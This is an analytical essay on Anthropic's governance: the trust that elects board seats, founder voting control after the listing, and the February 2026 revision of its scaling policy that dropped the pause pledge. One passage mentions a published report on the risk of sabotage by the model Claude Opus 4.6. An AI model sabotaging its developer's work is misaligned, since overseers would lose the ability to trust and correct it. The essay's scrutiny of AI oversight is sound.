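The trust has five seats. Anthropic (2026) says the trustees have no financial stake in the company and are independent of its managers and investors. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined in July. Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees, but the trustees now elect their successors and serve one-year terms. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* lists Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist who joined in October, as trustees.

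All four are distinguished, but none is known mainly for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the trust looks like a body for good governance and not for AI safety. His concern is reasonable, because trustees who can't tell a good safety test from a bad one may choose directors who can't either. However, a trustee's main task is to judge people, and experience running large institutions helps with that.

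The trust owns a special share that lets it elect and remove four directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO* points out that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive itself. It would have to persuade its directors to do so or replace them with people who would.

The trust's majority is also narrow. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026), lists the directors as of 7 October. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, held the two seats elected by ordinary shareholders. Investors with preferred shares had elected one director, and the trust had elected three. The trust's fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May, so the trust had gone more than four months without the majority it was entitled to. The board could split three against three, and the company's rules let the chief executive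 break a tie.

Outsiders knew little about how anyone could change or abolish the trust. The company's certificate of incorporation allowed the trust's share to become ordinary stock only if the trust and large majorities of several classes of shareholders agreed. But the agreement governing the trust was unpublished, and loops presumed that it let some large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust.

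### What the stock-market listing settled

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, confirmed the trust's power over four board seats. It also described a single share for the seven co-founders that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. The founders decide by majority how to vote this share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, so any four of them can control its votes.

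The founders have ordinary shares too. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts each founder's personal holding at about 1.6% of the total votes after the listing. If all seven vote together, they have

50.1% + 7 × 1.6% = 61.3%.

Public investors therefore cannot force Anthropic to release models faster, which would otherwise be a danger of a listing, but they also cannot replace careless managers.

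If fewer than three founders remain for 90 consecutive days in the company that holds their special share, a 450-day transition begins, after which the share disappears (International Business Times, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*). Until then, the trust may be less secure than its four seats suggest. Employees other than the founders receive shares that can vote on a few matters, and Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and these employees together to overrule the trust. Most of these employees would lose money if a delay lowered the share price.

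Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some governance rules. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that nominates directors. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI*, the company has also created a safety and risk committee made up of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both hold seats that belong to the trust. A committee of two can meet at short notice, but both members are part-time and neither comes from AI research.

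The prospectus is unclear about who decides whether to release a powerful but dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit requirement to defer to the board. The Responsible Scaling Policy does name the chief executive and the officer, but the company can change that policy without asking shareholders. Anthropic's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit, while OpenAI's must consider only its mission when deciding safety questions. Anthropic warned investors that it might delay or give up opportunities for the public's sake, which makes it harder for them to complain about a delay but does not require anyone to order one.

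### The pause pledge and the revision of February 2026

The 2023 policy set capability levels and the safeguards each level would need. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a critical essay, quotes the policy's statement that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if models got ahead of the safeguards. A longtime critic quoted in the essay says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast", as Ulysses was bound to resist the sirens.

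The pledge was always qualified. The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and the second also allowed this when a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. By May 2025, the policy promised that if the next set of safeguards was not ready, Anthropic would promptly reduce the risk to acceptable levels, which might not require a pause.

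On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 and dropped the pledge. It promised to keep its existing safeguards whatever competitors did. Stronger safeguards, such as security that could stop a foreign government from stealing model weights, became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic still commits to delaying its most capable models in some circumstances, for instance if it has a clear lead over everyone else. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause at any time.

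Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose revisions, and the board approves them in consultation with the trust. This means the people whose releases the pledge restricted also propose changes to it, and the trust can object to a change but not block it.

Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if it paused while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace of development and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". The company also said that the old rules had given it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

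What happened that month supports the second reason. On 10 February, Anthropic said its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to write a formal case that it had reduced the resulting risks to acceptable levels. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced both the threshold and the obligation with a much higher threshold. Anthropic thus withdrew the rule just as it was about to matter, though the timing does not prove that the company was trying to avoid the rule, and it had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

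Williams and Freund, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, at first disliked the revision because it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they feared other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their promises. They became more positive after studying it. They had never expected Anthropic to pause, given the escape clause, and they thought being honest about this was better than leaving in place a promise the company would not follow. They welcomed the Risk Reports but noted that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

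They are right that an honest policy is better than a false promise. But their argument implies that the pledge would probably have failed under pressure, which is when outsiders would have relied on it. A bank that finds its capital requirement too expensive has to persuade a regulator to change it, whereas Anthropic only had to follow its own procedure to change its pledge, and the public could do nothing except criticise.

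Later revisions strengthened oversight in some ways and weakened it in others. In April Anthropic gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, and in July it restricted who could read the full reports. Anthropic can currently publish a new version of the policy on the day it takes effect, so it could relax a rule and release a model under the new rule the same day. Requiring the trust's consent for any revision that weakens a safeguard, and several months' notice before it takes effect, would make the policy more reliable while still letting Anthropic change it.

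### What the trustees can know

In the Three Lines model, internal auditors tell the board whether it should rely on what the chief executive says. The trust strengthens the board's independence but does not do the auditors' job. Trustees get regular briefings, Risk Reports and the staff criticism attached to them. Management prepares the briefings and reports, so an error in them can reach the officer, the directors and the trustees.

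The trust's new right to request an outside review is the best remedy so far, because reviewers see the report with almost no redactions. But the reviewers comment on a report that the company wrote, and the trustees need some reason for suspicion before they request a review. An internal audit unit would look for problems continuously. The policy commits the company to regular internal reviews of how it applies the policy, but does not require the reviewers to be independent of management. Anthropic's Nasdaq listing does not require an internal audit function either. The company could create one, have it report to the safety and risk committee, and send every audit report to the trust.

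In the release example, Anthropic's evaluators would give the 30% estimate to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, and either could insist on the six-week test. If both wanted to release, the board could stop them, but the policy would not require anyone to tell the directors within the 14 days. The trust could not order a delay. It could only replace directors, and the new ones might not act in time. If the company had justified the release by pointing to its competitors, however, the Risk Report would need the trust's approval. Afterwards, the chief executive would answer to a board that the trust mostly appoints, and the policy sets no personal penalty. A founder with about 3% of the company would bear roughly $6 million of the $200 million cost of waiting, or a little over $1 million after giving away 80% of their equity, as The Straits Times says the founders have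 pledged to do.

### Control through appointments

Choosing directors has advantages over approving each release. The trustees do not need to understand every test or be available at a few days' notice, and they gain nothing from a successful launch. Directors who know that the trust can remove them have a reason to take its concerns seriously before any dispute begins. The power also covers decisions that no policy anticipated, such as whether to sell the company or start a dangerous line of research. It is harder to change than the Responsible Scaling Policy because it rests on the company's legal structure.

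The drawback is that appointments work slowly. The trust left a seat empty for more than four months, and removing a director in the middle of a dispute would be much harder. Nobody outside the company has seen the trust use its power against management. The nearest comparison is the failed dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023, when employees and investors sided with him against the directors. Anthropic's trustees could face the same pressure from employees who now hold publicly traded shares.

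The arrangement also depends on very few people. Frazier called the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". If the trustees choose well, their directors may restrain the company for years without a public conflict. But outsiders would also see no conflict if the directors were afraid to intervene, and the trust publishes little that would help anyone tell the difference. Releasing minutes of its dealings with the board after a delay would provide some evidence.
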